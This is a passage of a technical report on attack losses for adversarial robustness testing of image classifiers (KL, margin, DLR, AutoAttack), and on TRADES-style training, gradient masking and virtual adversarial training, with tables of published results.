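If that value is positive, the picture is misclassified. They also prove the converse, that no adversarial example exists if the highest possible value is zero or negative (leaving ties aside). But applying the converse requires the true maximum for every rival class, which gradient steps on a deep network may not find, so a failed run of BETA does not prove robustness.

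On nine leading CIFAR-10 networks, BETA with a perturbation budget of 8/255, 30 steps and one start per rival class left robust accuracy only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack did. The targeted DLR attack, also with 30 steps, matched or slightly outperformed BETA on all nine. Both methods search separately for each rival class, which seems to matter more than whether the loss is a plain difference or a ratio.

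The amount of computation grows with the number of rival classes to try. Each image has nine in CIFAR-10 and 999 in ImageNet, so on ImageNet a tester would normally try only the most likely ones.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts a picture as broken if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein chose these:

- APGD on the cross-entropy, with 100 steps
- APGD on the targeted DLR loss, with nine targets and 100 steps each
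- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also with nine targets and 100 steps each
- Square Attack, which tries random changes without using gradients and may query the network 5,000 times

The attack suite gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 published networks without random parts. The reduction was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8 of those 13.

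The individual results show why one attack is not enough. APGD on the cross-entropy left one CIFAR-10 network with 89.48% accuracy, while the targeted DLR attack reduced it to zero. On another network, FAB failed on every correctly classified image and the targeted DLR attack left 32.34% accuracy, but Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left only about 20%. The four attacks together reduced it to 18.50% because they succeeded on partly different images. When a gradient-free attack does better than every gradient-based one, gradient masking is a likely cause.

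The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable of the four. It was always less than 12 points behind the best attack on the same network, while the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind. Croce and Hein recommend the suite as a minimum test, not as proof that no stronger attack exists.

### Changing the loss during the search

An attacker can also start the search with cross-entropy and finish it with a margin-type loss. Al-Najjar and Jelasity changed the loss that APGD uses for its initial gradient, before the main loop. They also tested a version that starts with the sign-reversed targeted DLR loss, which pushes each image away from its tenth most likely class. Differentiating this loss shows that, while the true label ranks first, the push lowers the logits of the label and the tenth class and raises those of the third and fourth.

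The table gives the robust accuracy they found for three WideResNet-28-10 networks, with a budget of 8/255, 100 steps and one start.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy throughout | 70.28% | 44.06% | 37.43% |
| DLR first, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 43.01% | 36.45% |
| DLR throughout | 68.23% | 39.59% | 32.52% |
| Cross-entropy first, then DLR | 67.67% | 39.00% | 31.44% |
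| The same, with steps away from the tenth class | 67.44% | 38.94% | 31.40% |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29% | 38.81% | 31.28% |

Starting with cross-entropy closed more than half of the remaining gap between DLR and the targeted attack, without extra computation. On Tiny ImageNet, the hybrid attacks took about 650 seconds and the targeted attack about 3,300. The near-tie between rival classes may explain why starting with cross-entropy helps, since cross-entropy lowers the label's score even when DLR would barely change it.

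Cross-entropy also fell further behind the targeted attack as the number of classes rose. The gap was 3.0 points with 10 classes, 5.3 with 100 and 6.2 with Tiny ImageNet's 200. This would be expected if probability spreads over more competing classes, although the three networks also differ in other ways.

Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), the multi-stage attack of Liu and colleagues, follows the same order. The first stage maximises −q_y. The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient times q_y, so with sign steps the attack moves exactly as it would under cross-entropy. Later stages maximise the best rival's probability minus the label's, divided by a term that depends on the gap between the best rival and a lower-ranked class. Until the attack succeeds, this lowers the probability of the third most likely class, then the fourth and the fifth, so that their probability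 can go to the best rival. The attack then repeats all the stages.

The tests used WideResNet-28-10 networks for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and 1,000 steps in total. The results are error rates, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | TRADES | MART |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 49.15% | 45.91% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 49.61% | 46.81% |
| PGD, margin loss | 52.62% | 48.16% |
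| APGD, DLR | 52.86% | 50.36% |
| AutoAttack | 53.02% | 52.16% |
| SDM | 53.30% | 52.35% |

MART is a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images. SDM alone slightly outperformed AutoAttack on both networks. Replacing the APGD parts of AutoAttack with SDM raised the error rates further, to 53.81% and 52.93%.

Cross-entropy was sometimes more effective than the margin loss. With a Euclidean budget of 1.0, it produced an error rate of 59.63% on the TRADES network, against 52.31% for the margin loss. A tester should therefore run both, particularly when the budget is not in the maximum norm.

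None of these comparisons of margin, DLR, per-class and hybrid losses includes the KL attack or variants of it that use several starts, the reverse KL or an initial cross-entropy step. The test by Fakorede and colleagues covers only two adversarially trained networks on one dataset. Based on the formulas, the KL attack should come much closer to cross-entropy on an ordinary, very confident network, because the two gradients are nearly equal once the search is under way. A controlled test would have to confirm this.

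### Keeping a divergence but changing the reference

An attacker can also use a divergence to aim for a label flip by moving the output towards a chosen distribution instead of away from the clean one. In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2019) create the target by swapping the probabilities of the top two classes in the clean output, then minimise the forward KL from this target to the perturbed output.

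For the cat-dog-fox output (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), the target r is (0.30, 0.60, 0.10). The weights for this attack are r_j − q_j, which are (−0.30, 0.30, 0) at the clean picture. The gradient is no longer zero, and it points in the same direction as the gradient of the margin loss, down for cat and up for dog.

The forward KL from r to the clean output is 0.208 nats. A divergence below 0.051 nats now guarantees that the label has changed to dog, because any output with a different top class is at least that far from r, by the flip threshold derived earlier. Minimizing this loss also pushes the other probabilities toward their target values, which a flip doesn't require.

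Malinin and Gales wanted an attack that changes the label without making the output look unusually uncertain, because a detector checks for uncertainty. Exchanging the probabilities of the predicted class and the runner-up changes the label but leaves the entropy the same. They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using PGD with momentum and a large budget of 30 in the maximum norm. It changed the label to the runner-up and escaped detection on both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one.

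The attack was less successful against the Prior Networks, which output a distribution over possible class probabilities and so provide further measures of uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, the joint success rate, a score for fooling both the classifier and the detector, was 0.25 after 1,000 steps, compared with the maximum of 0.5 on the other networks. These tests compare defences under the same loss, so they don't show whether a margin loss would have flipped more labels.

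Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, use a bounded divergence for another purpose. A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, so one perturbation has to flip many thousands of labels at once. They maximise the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each pixel's output q and its correct label e, written as a distribution with all its weight on one class:

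JS(q, e) = ½ KL(q‖m) + ½ KL(e‖m), with m = (q + e)/2

The Jensen-Shannon loss here compares the perturbed output with the correct label rather than the clean output, so this is not a KL attack in the sense used in this report. For a one-hot label e, the loss is ln 2 + ½[q_y ln q_y − (1 + q_y) ln(1 + q_y)], where q_y is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. The loss depends only on q_y and never exceeds ln 2. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient times ½ q_y ln((1 + q_y)/q_y).

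For one image with one label, that factor only rescales the gradient, so PGD with sign steps would behave like a cross-entropy attack until rounding interferes. In segmentation, the factor determines how much each pixel counts in the sum. The table shows the size of the weight on the label's logit, and its last column is for the loss 1 − q_y.

| Label's probability | Cross-entropy | Jensen-Shannon | 1 − q_y |
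| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.034 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.137 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.108 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.023 | 0.01 |

With cross-entropy, a pixel that is already badly misclassified contributes ten times as much to the gradient as one whose correct class still has probability 0.90. The Jensen-Shannon divergence gives the misclassified pixel less weight, so the attack step depends more on pixels that are still correctly classified.

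On a normally trained segmentation network for the PASCAL VOC dataset, with a budget of 0.5/255 and 300 steps, the Jensen-Shannon attack lowered the share of correctly labelled pixels from 93.4% to 36.7%. Two earlier segmentation attacks lowered it to 43.0% and 46.9%, and a cross-entropy loss that ignores misclassified pixels lowered it to 33.2%. The Jensen-Shannon attack was the best single attack in 7 of 18 combinations of network and budget.

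In a newer comparison, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, use a family of losses with an adjustable parameter s:

(1 − q_y^(1−s)) / (1 − s)

The loss equals 1 − q_y at s = 0 and approaches cross-entropy as s approaches 1. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by q_y^(1−s), so a low s concentrates the attack on confident, correctly labelled pixels. The attack starts with s below zero and raises it to 1 during the search. Over three datasets, with 300 steps and one random start for every attack, this schedule had a better average rank than cross-entropy, the Jensen-Shannon attack and three other segmentation attacks. No fixed s was best everywhere. The comparison did not include the KL divergence between clean and perturbed outputs.

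### A procedure for testing

A tester who starts from a KL attack can turn it into a sound test of the label as follows.

1. Classify the clean pictures first. If true labels are available, count every clean mistake as a failure of the classifier and attack only the rest. Without them, use the predicted label and call the result stability.

2. Run the KL attack from a random start and record the predicted label at every step. Save the first picture whose label differs, even if the divergence keeps rising afterwards. Ordinary PGD returns the last picture and APGD the one with the highest loss, and under a KL loss either may have gone back to the original label.

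3. Repeat the search from several starts, including pairs that use the same noise with opposite signs. A picture counts as broken if any run flips its label.

4. Add an attack on the cross-entropy and one on the margin loss, with the same budget and at least as many steps. Then run a targeted attack for each rival, or for the most likely ones if there are many classes. With two or three classes, use plain logit differences for the targeted attacks, because the targeted DLR loss needs four.

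5. Run AutoAttack and combine its results with those of the earlier attacks, picture by picture. If the network has random parts, average the gradient over repeated passes, as Croce and Hein do with 20 passes per step. If Square Attack breaks many pictures that the gradient attacks miss, look for gradient masking before trusting any of the other figures.

6. Report the robust accuracy after all the attacks, with the budget, norm, number of steps and number of starts. Give the KL divergence separately, with its direction and unit, and show its spread over the pictures as well as the average. It helps to split these values by whether the label flipped.

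## Training against the KL attack and judging the result

TRADES uses a KL attack for training, although such an attack is a poor test of whether the label can change. It runs the attack on every batch of training images to produce the perturbed images on which the network learns to keep its output steady.

### Robust error in two parts

Zhang and colleagues derive TRADES for two classes. The network gives a picture one score f(x), whose sign is the predicted label, and the true label Y is +1 or −1. A classifier under attack can fail on a picture because it already gets the clean version wrong, which counts towards its natural error. It can also get the clean version right while some allowed perturbation flips the label, which counts towards its boundary error. No picture belongs to both groups, so

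robust error = natural error + boundary error

In the TRADES paper's example with points on a line, the ideal classifier has a natural error of 0 and a boundary error of 1, for a robust error of 1. The classifier that always predicts "positive" has a natural error of ½ and a boundary error of 0, for a robust error of ½.

Gradient descent cannot minimise a count of mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues replace the count with a smooth loss φ. One choice is the logistic loss φ(t) = log₂(1 + e^(−t)), where t = f(X)Y is positive when the classifier is right. They prove that

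R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ) + E[max φ(f(X)f(X′)/λ)]

The left side contains the robust error and the lowest natural error any classifier could reach. R_φ is the average of φ on clean pictures, and R*_φ is its lowest possible value. The function ψ⁻¹ converts the excess loss, R_φ − R*_φ, into a limit on the excess natural error. The maximum is over all perturbed pictures X′ within the budget, and λ can be any positive number.

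The last term is an upper bound on the boundary error. If a perturbation flips the predicted label, f(X) and f(X′) have opposite signs, so their product is negative and φ is at least 1. The term averages the maximum of φ for each picture, so it is at least the share of pictures whose predicted label can flip. The term doesn't contain the true label, so the attack in TRADES doesn't need one.

A second theorem shows that the bound is tight in the worst case, meaning that the two sides are almost equal for some data distribution, classifier and λ. The bound can still be loose for a particular network. Zhang and colleagues checked it on a network that tells handwritten 1s from 3s, and describe the differences between the two sides as very small. With λ = 2 the difference was 0.67 percentage points, but the robust error was only 0.57%, so the bound was about twice the true value.

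### What changes with more than two classes

For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues minimise

cross-entropy(clean output, label) + β · max L(clean output, perturbed output)

where β = 1/λ. They call this extension a heuristic. In the paper L is the cross-entropy, while the released code uses the forward KL. The attack is the same either way, but training can also change the entropy of the clean output, by which the two losses differ, and the proof depends on that term.

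The argument that bounds the boundary error requires a loss that is at least 1 whenever the label flips. The KL divergence can be far smaller than that. If the clean output is (0.51, 0.49), the label can flip at a KL of 0.0002 nats, and this minimum approaches zero as the clean output approaches a tie. No constant multiple of the KL is therefore guaranteed to be at least 1 at every flip, so the average KL gives no upper bound on the boundary error.

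The soft-label cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is at least 1 at every flip, for any number of classes. Like the forward KL, the cross-entropy is lowest among flips next to the tie where the top two classes have equal probability and the others keep their clean probabilities. At that tie, it equals the entropy of the perturbed output, which is at least ln 2 because no class has more than half of the probability. The bound holds for the printed version of TRADES but not for the KL version.

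The KL term does not penalize uncertainty when the clean and perturbed outputs match. If both outputs are (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), the KL is zero, but the soft-label cross-entropy is 0.898 nats, and training could lower it by making both outputs more confident. With the KL term, only the ordinary cross-entropy on the true labels rewards confidence.

The proof also assumes the true maximum over the budget. Training uses the best perturbation that a short search finds, so the computed loss can be lower than the one in the theorem.

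### The training loop

For CIFAR-10, one round of TRADES goes like this:

1. Take 128 training pictures and add a little random noise to each copy that the attack will perturb.
2. Run 10 steps of PGD on the KL divergence, with the network's parameters fixed.
3. Add up the cross-entropy of the clean outputs on the true labels and β times the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed outputs.
4. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the parameters, through both outputs, and take a step with a learning rate of 0.1.

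The setting β controls the balance between accuracy and robustness. Zhang and colleagues varied it on a ResNet-18 and measured robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Most of the gain in robust accuracy comes at small values of β. Raising β from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises robust accuracy by 1.0 point. The main results use a larger network, a WideResNet-34-10, with β = 1 or 6. With β = 6, it reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy, against 87.30% and 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues under the same attack. Running the attack for 1,000 steps instead of 20 lowered the 56.61% only to 56.43%, though AutoAttack was not yet available.

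### Why an attack that rarely flips the label can still be useful

Suppose that a cat picture has the clean output (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and that the budget allows three perturbed outputs, all of which appeared in earlier examples:

| Perturbed output (cat, dog, fox) | Cross-entropy on "cat" | Forward KL | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.02 | 0.956 | cat |
| (0.50, 0.10, 0.40) | 0.69 | 0.300 | cat |
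| (0.44, 0.46, 0.10) | 0.82 | 0.058 | dog |

A KL attack picks the first output. Ordinary adversarial training minimises the cross-entropy on perturbed pictures, which is already 0.02 for this output, so the network would learn almost nothing from it. The TRADES loss is high there, so the network learns to make its clean and perturbed outputs more alike. The KL attack is useful for TRADES training because it searches for the perturbed pictures on which the KL term is largest.

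Making a classifier's output steadier can also make its label steadier. If training pushes the largest divergence that any perturbation within the budget can cause below a picture's flip threshold, no such perturbation can change the label. This works best on pictures the classifier labels confidently, where the threshold is around half a nat or more.

In *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that another reason TRADES might train well is that its loss is easier to minimise than that of ordinary adversarial training. If the clean output lies on a straight line between the label and the perturbed output, the cross-entropy on the perturbed picture is at least the cross-entropy on the clean picture plus the KL divergence between the two outputs. With two classes, the clean output lies on this line whenever the perturbed picture is harder to classify than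 the clean one.

In the earlier two-class example, the clean probability of the correct class is 0.6. The inequality holds when the attack lowers this to 0.356, since the cross-entropy is then 1.03 and the TRADES loss with β = 1 is 0.51 + 0.12 = 0.63. But a KL attack can also raise the probability to 0.803, which reverses the inequality because the cross-entropy is then 0.22 and the TRADES loss is 0.62. The inequality is also little guide to the usual β = 6, for which the TRADES loss in the first case is 1.25, above the cross-entropy of 1.03. A lower loss also isn't necessarily easier to minimise.

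Wu and colleagues found that the robust accuracy of TRADES stops rising once β exceeds 9, while clean accuracy keeps falling. They tried splitting the KL term again, at an image from partway through the attack, and separately tried rewarding high entropy in the output. Each change improved robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. They are more sceptical of weakening the training attack, for example by stopping it early. They think this makes training easier but limits the robustness that carries over to new images.

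### Varying the attack loss and the training loss separately

TRADES differs from ordinary adversarial training in both the loss that the attack maximises and the loss that training minimises. Gowal and colleagues separated the two changes in 2020 by training WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with every combination of three attack losses and two training losses. The attacks used 10 PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. They repeated the grid with 500,000 extra images labelled by a separate classifier.

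The robust accuracies below come from a strong combination of attacks, including Auto-PGD and a targeted attack on the margin loss.

| Training loss | Attack loss | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra data | Robust, extra data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| Ordinary | KL | 88.21% | 48.53% | 91.86% | 56.89% |
| Ordinary | Margin | 85.12% | 48.79% | 90.01% | 55.18% |
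| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01% | 52.76% | 89.12% | 58.98% |
| TRADES | KL | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |
| TRADES | Margin | 81.60% | 51.28% | 86.88% | 57.82% |

With ordinary adversarial training, KL examples gave 2.3 points less robust accuracy and 3.4 points more clean accuracy than cross-entropy examples. We would expect this if some KL examples are easy pictures like the first one in the table above, on which the classifier is more confident than before, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

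With the TRADES training loss, the cross-entropy attack was better by 0.85 points without the extra data, and the KL attack was better by 0.47 points with it. These differences are small, and Gowal and colleagues trained most settings only twice, keeping the network that did better on validation images. They trained the ordinary cross-entropy baseline ten times, and its robust accuracy varied by about 0.23 points without extra data and 0.25 with it. If the other settings vary as much, two single runs would typically differ by about a third of a point. In that case, the 2.3-point loss is far too large to be chance, but the reversal with extra data could easily be chance.

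Training with the KL attack seems to have little or no downside, provided the training loss is also a KL divergence. A cross-entropy attack is a reasonable alternative within TRADES when the training data is labelled, since the labels it needs are already available.

The margin loss did worse in training than its reputation as an attack would suggest. Ordinary adversarial training on margin examples produced a network with 54.72% robust accuracy against 40 steps of PGD on the margin loss, the highest in the grid without extra data. Stronger attacks lowered this to 48.79%, a drop of 5.93 points. With extra data, the drop was 6.35 points. Gowal and colleagues take these drops as a sign of gradient masking. The corresponding drops for the KL attack within TRADES were only 1.9 and 1.7 points.

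Part of the advantage of TRADES over ordinary adversarial training also comes from tuning. When Gowal and colleagues raised the perturbation budget in ordinary adversarial training from 8/255 to 9.6/255, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose to 51.81%, close to the 51.91% of TRADES, and clean accuracy was 0.9 points higher than with TRADES. With extra data, TRADES kept a lead of 0.7 points. Gowal and colleagues chose TRADES for their best networks, which reached 57.20% robust accuracy without extra data and 65.88% with it. Larger networks, a different activation function and averaging the parameters over training also contributed to these results.

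### Reweighting the KL attack

A KL attack can waste its effort by spreading probability over many rivals. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Robustness and Generalization of Deep Neural Network*, propose multiplying the KL divergence by

e^(γ·S)

where S is the standard deviation of the probabilities of the wrong classes and γ sets the strength. S is zero when all wrong classes are equally likely and large when one of them stands out. An attacker who maximises the product therefore has a reason to favour a single rival, while training has a reason to keep the wrong classes level. If nine wrong classes are exactly level, the correct class wins with any probability above 0.1.

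But the printed formula computes S on the clean output, which the attacker cannot change. The factor is therefore constant during the attack, and PGD with sign steps would produce the same perturbations as before. The proof that the new attack is more effective differentiates S on the perturbed output, so the proposal changes the attack only if the code does the same.

Even then the effect can be too small. In the earlier ten-class example, the top class had probability 0.91 and each of the others had 0.01. Moving 0.80 from the top class and spreading it evenly over the other nine kept the label and gave a KL of 1.72 nats, with S = 0. Moving 0.50 to a single other class flipped the label but gave only 0.69 nats, with S = 0.167. The product is larger for the flip only if γ is above about 5.5, and Yang and colleagues tested values up to 5.

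They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with two learning-rate schedules. At β = 6, the results were:

| γ | Clean, multistep | AutoAttack, multistep | Clean, cyclic | AutoAttack, cyclic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (TRADES) | 81.88% | 47.1% | 82.03% | 48.0% |
| 1 | 83.52% | 47.5% | 83.23% | 47.7% |
| 3 | 84.97% | 47.1% | 84.82% | 48.6% |
| 5 | 86.47% | 45.8% | 85.58% | 46.5% |

With γ = 3, clean accuracy rose by about 3 points and robust accuracy hardly changed. Yang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only 1,000 images, which leaves a standard error of about 1.6 points on each robust accuracy, so differences of half a point are well within sampling error. The gain in clean accuracy looks real, and lowering β to get it would have sacrificed more robust accuracy. At β = 1 without reweighting, the multistep network had 86.67% clean accuracy but only 41.9% under AutoAttack.

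Strong reweighting with a weak KL term can reduce robustness. At β = 1 and γ = 5, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 28.8% with both schedules. The training loss and the attack loss contain the same factor, so we can't tell from these results what reweighting only the attack would do.

### Two outputs, two different gradients

When TRADES updates the network, the KL term acts on both the clean and the perturbed output, but not equally. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, separate the two effects. For the perturbed logits the gradient is the familiar q_j − p_j. For the clean logits it is

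p_j Σ_k p_k (u_j − u_k)

where u_j is the clean logit of class j minus its perturbed logit. The next table gives both gradients for the uncertain and the confident picture from the section on writing the loss.

| Picture | Gradient on | cat | dog | fox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertain | Perturbed logits | −0.100 | −0.200 | 0.300 |
| Uncertain | Clean logits | −0.071 | 0.239 | −0.169 |
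| Confident | Perturbed logits | −0.280 | 0.235 | 0.045 |
| Confident | Clean logits | 0.059 | −0.046 | −0.013 |

Training moves the logits against the gradient. On the confident picture, it raises the perturbed cat logit, as intended, but also lowers the clean cat logit about a fifth as strongly. On the uncertain picture, the two effects are similar in size. This may be one reason a large β reduces clean accuracy.

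Cui and colleagues then write down a loss with exactly these gradients:

¼ Σ_j Σ_k p_j p_k (u_j − u_k)² − Σ_j p_j ln q_j

The first part is a weighted squared error that passes gradients only to the clean logits, with the weights p_j p_k held constant. It equals half the variance of the logit changes, which also approximates the KL for small perturbations. The second part is the soft-label cross-entropy, which passes gradients only to the perturbed logits. Their sum has the same gradients as the KL but a different value.

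Separating the two parts allows each to be changed independently. Cui and colleagues let the squared error act on the perturbed logits as well as the clean ones. They also replace the single-picture weights p_j p_k with weights computed from the average output over all training pictures of the same class. When the network misclassifies a picture, its output for that picture gives the most weight to the wrong class, and the class average is less likely to do so.

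The successor is Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, revised in June 2026. It adds an exponent, usually 0.4, that makes the weights more even. On the confident picture, the pair cat and dog has 196 times the weight of the pair dog and fox, and the exponent reduces this to about 8. They added the changes one at a time on CIFAR-100, starting from an improved version of TRADES:

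| Loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Decoupled KL, same gradients | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| Squared error acts on both outputs | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| More even weights | 64.15% | 31.70% |
| More even weights from class averages | 65.76% | 31.91% |

Letting the squared error act on both outputs made hardly any difference, even though the unequal gradients motivated the work. Most of the gain in robust accuracy came from the exponent. The 2023 paper reported the same final figures but attributed all of the last improvement to the class averages, which mainly helped clean accuracy according to the newer breakdown.

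Raising weights below 1 to the power 0.4 also makes them larger. The weight for cat and dog rises from 0.015 to 0.185, so the squared error becomes much stronger as well as more even. Some of the benefit may come from that extra strength.

### KL-based training in 2025 and 2026

The cleanest comparison takes an existing method that trains with the KL on millions of generated pictures, and replaces only the loss. Cui and colleagues did this with WideResNet-28-10 networks and averaged three runs:

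| Data | Loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 20 million generated pictures | KL | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 million generated pictures | Generalised KL | 92.16% | 67.75% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 million generated pictures | KL | 72.58% | 38.83% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 million generated pictures | Generalised KL | 73.65% | 39.37% |

The new loss adds about half a point of robust accuracy. The 2023 version had already reached 67.75% on CIFAR-10 and 39.18% on CIFAR-100 in the same settings, so the successor barely improves on it here.

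Adding data helps much more than changing the loss. The generalised loss reached 57.09% on CIFAR-10 without generated images. An ordinary KL loss with 20 million generated images scored 10 points higher, on a slightly smaller network.

Cui and colleagues describe their results as the state of the art on RobustBench. For CIFAR-10, this can only be true among comparable networks, because the most robust CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel took from the ranking has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, 7.5 points higher than theirs. The comparison supports only the narrower claim that the plain KL is still a strong training loss and that a modified version can improve on it slightly.

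### When TRADES only looks robust

All the figures in the last two tables come from AutoAttack. This matters for TRADES because PGD can overestimate the robustness of networks trained with it. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with the same settings but different random seeds. One ordinary run had 24.4% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD on validation images and 20.3% under AutoAttack on test images. Another had higher accuracy under PGD, at 28.7%, but only 10.4% under AutoAttack, so choosing between the two by PGD would have selected the worse network.

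They count a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD is at least 8 points higher than under the gradient-free Square Attack. With a learning rate of 0.1 throughout training, they found this many unstable runs out of ten:

| β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A lower learning rate made training more stable at β = 3. With a batch size of 128, all ten runs were unstable at a learning rate of 0.05, and none were at 0.01. At β = 1, every run was unstable at every learning rate tested.

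The number of classes also seems to affect stability. On CIFAR-10, with a batch of 256, one of six runs was unstable at β = 1 and none at β = 3 or 6. On Tiny ImageNet, two of three runs were unstable at β = 1, all three at β = 3 and none at β = 6.

Li and colleagues also tested lowering the learning rate during training, as most recipes do. On CIFAR-100, all three runs at β = 1 were still unstable, with an average accuracy of 28.8% under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack. None of the three runs at β = 3 was unstable, nor were any at β = 6. The usual setting for CIFAR-10, β = 6, therefore looks fairly safe, but the evidence is thin, since six stable runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% at the 95% confidence level.

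Square Attack doing better than PGD already suggests gradient masking. For a second sign, Li and colleagues use the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which measures how much further the loss could rise within the budget from the picture where PGD stopped, if the gradient there stayed the same. The pixel value in the earlier example is 120 in the clean picture and may range from 112 to 128. If the gradient is positive and PGD stopped at 128, the pixel value contributes zero because it can't go any higher. If PGD stopped at 125 instead, it contributes three times the gradient. If PGD stopped at 128 but the gradient is negative, the value should have gone to 112, so it contributes 16 times the size of the gradient. FOSC is the sum of these contributions over all pixel values.

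In the unstable runs, FOSC rose sharply within an epoch, while accuracy under PGD changed only a little. Gradient directions were also less consistent from one PGD step to the next, and plots of the loss around an image were jagged. At the batch level, the gradient of the KL term spiked suddenly, while the cross-entropy gradient stayed fairly steady. Li and colleagues conclude that the network overfits to the KL attack and settles where large changes are hard to find with gradient-based attacks in general.

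They also point to epochs in which the network classified the attacked training pictures more accurately than the clean ones, which they call clearly abnormal. This is less strange than it sounds, because a KL attack can correct wrong predictions and make right ones more confident. The timing is better evidence than the higher accuracy itself, because the gap between clean and attacked accuracy dropped suddenly when FOSC rose.

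Some runs recovered on their own after an unusually large update that briefly lowered clean accuracy. The proposed remedy imitates this. After each epoch, the trainer computes FOSC on the validation images. If it exceeds a threshold, the trainer adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. The trainer also never selects a checkpoint whose FOSC is too high. On seeds that had been unstable, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in ordinary runs. Adversarial weight perturbation, an established method for smoothing the loss, did not solve the problem.

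FOSC misses masking when the softmax saturates and the gradient is exactly zero, because every pixel then contributes zero and the attack appears to have converged perfectly. Anyone who trains with TRADES should therefore also run Square Attack on some validation images before choosing a checkpoint, particularly when β is small or there are many classes.

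## When a changed distribution is itself the goal

For some purposes it doesn't matter whether the predicted label changes, because the system depends on the probabilities themselves. Examples are a network that learns from unlabelled images, a hospital system that refers uncertain scans to a doctor, and a language model that samples its next word. But each has its own measure of success, and the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed outputs is often only a rough substitute for it.

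### Learning from unlabelled pictures

In semi-supervised learning, only a few of the training examples have labels. Miyato and colleagues train the classifier to minimize the sum of the cross-entropy on the labelled pictures and the average KL divergence that the virtual adversarial perturbation causes on all pictures, labelled or not. The goal is a low error on new, unperturbed pictures.

The KL term is large where the network's output changes quickly between similar pictures. Reducing it makes similar pictures share a label. The few known labels then spread through each cluster, and the boundary between classes moves into the gaps between clusters.

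Miyato and colleagues compared this with training on perturbations in random directions. The table gives test errors:

| Data | Labels | Random | Virtual adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 100 | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1,000 | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 18.56% | 14.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.30% | 5.81% |

On CIFAR-10, the advantage is 3.7 points with 4,000 labels and 0.5 points with all 50,000, though the 50,000-label experiment also used a larger network.

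Random directions change the output so little because most eigenvalues of the curvature matrix H are zero. For small perturbations, a random direction gives a KL divergence proportional to the average eigenvalue of H, while the best direction gives one proportional to the largest. With ten classes, at most nine of the 3,072 eigenvalues are nonzero, because H is built from ten logit gradients and adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the output probabilities. The average eigenvalue is therefore at most 9/3,072, or about 0.3%, of the largest.

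Random perturbations also make the training gradient noisier. To check whether noise alone explained the random method's worse results, Miyato and colleagues averaged the gradients of nine random perturbations per update on MNIST. This reduced the noise to a similar level early in training, but the random method still did worse.

Later semi-supervised methods have much lower errors than these 2017 results on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, largely because they use strong image augmentation. Even in the original experiments, small shifts and mirror images lowered the best error from 13.15% to 10.55%.

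The same perturbations can help to choose which examples people should label. In *Uncertainty Sentence Sampling by Virtual Adversarial Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compute one for every unlabelled sentence. Because words can't change by small amounts, the researchers perturb the vector that BERT, a language model, produces for each sentence. They group the perturbations into 100 clusters, request a label for the sentence whose perturbation is nearest each centre, retrain the network and repeat. They evaluate the method on test sentences using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On four datasets, it did about as well as the alternatives or better.

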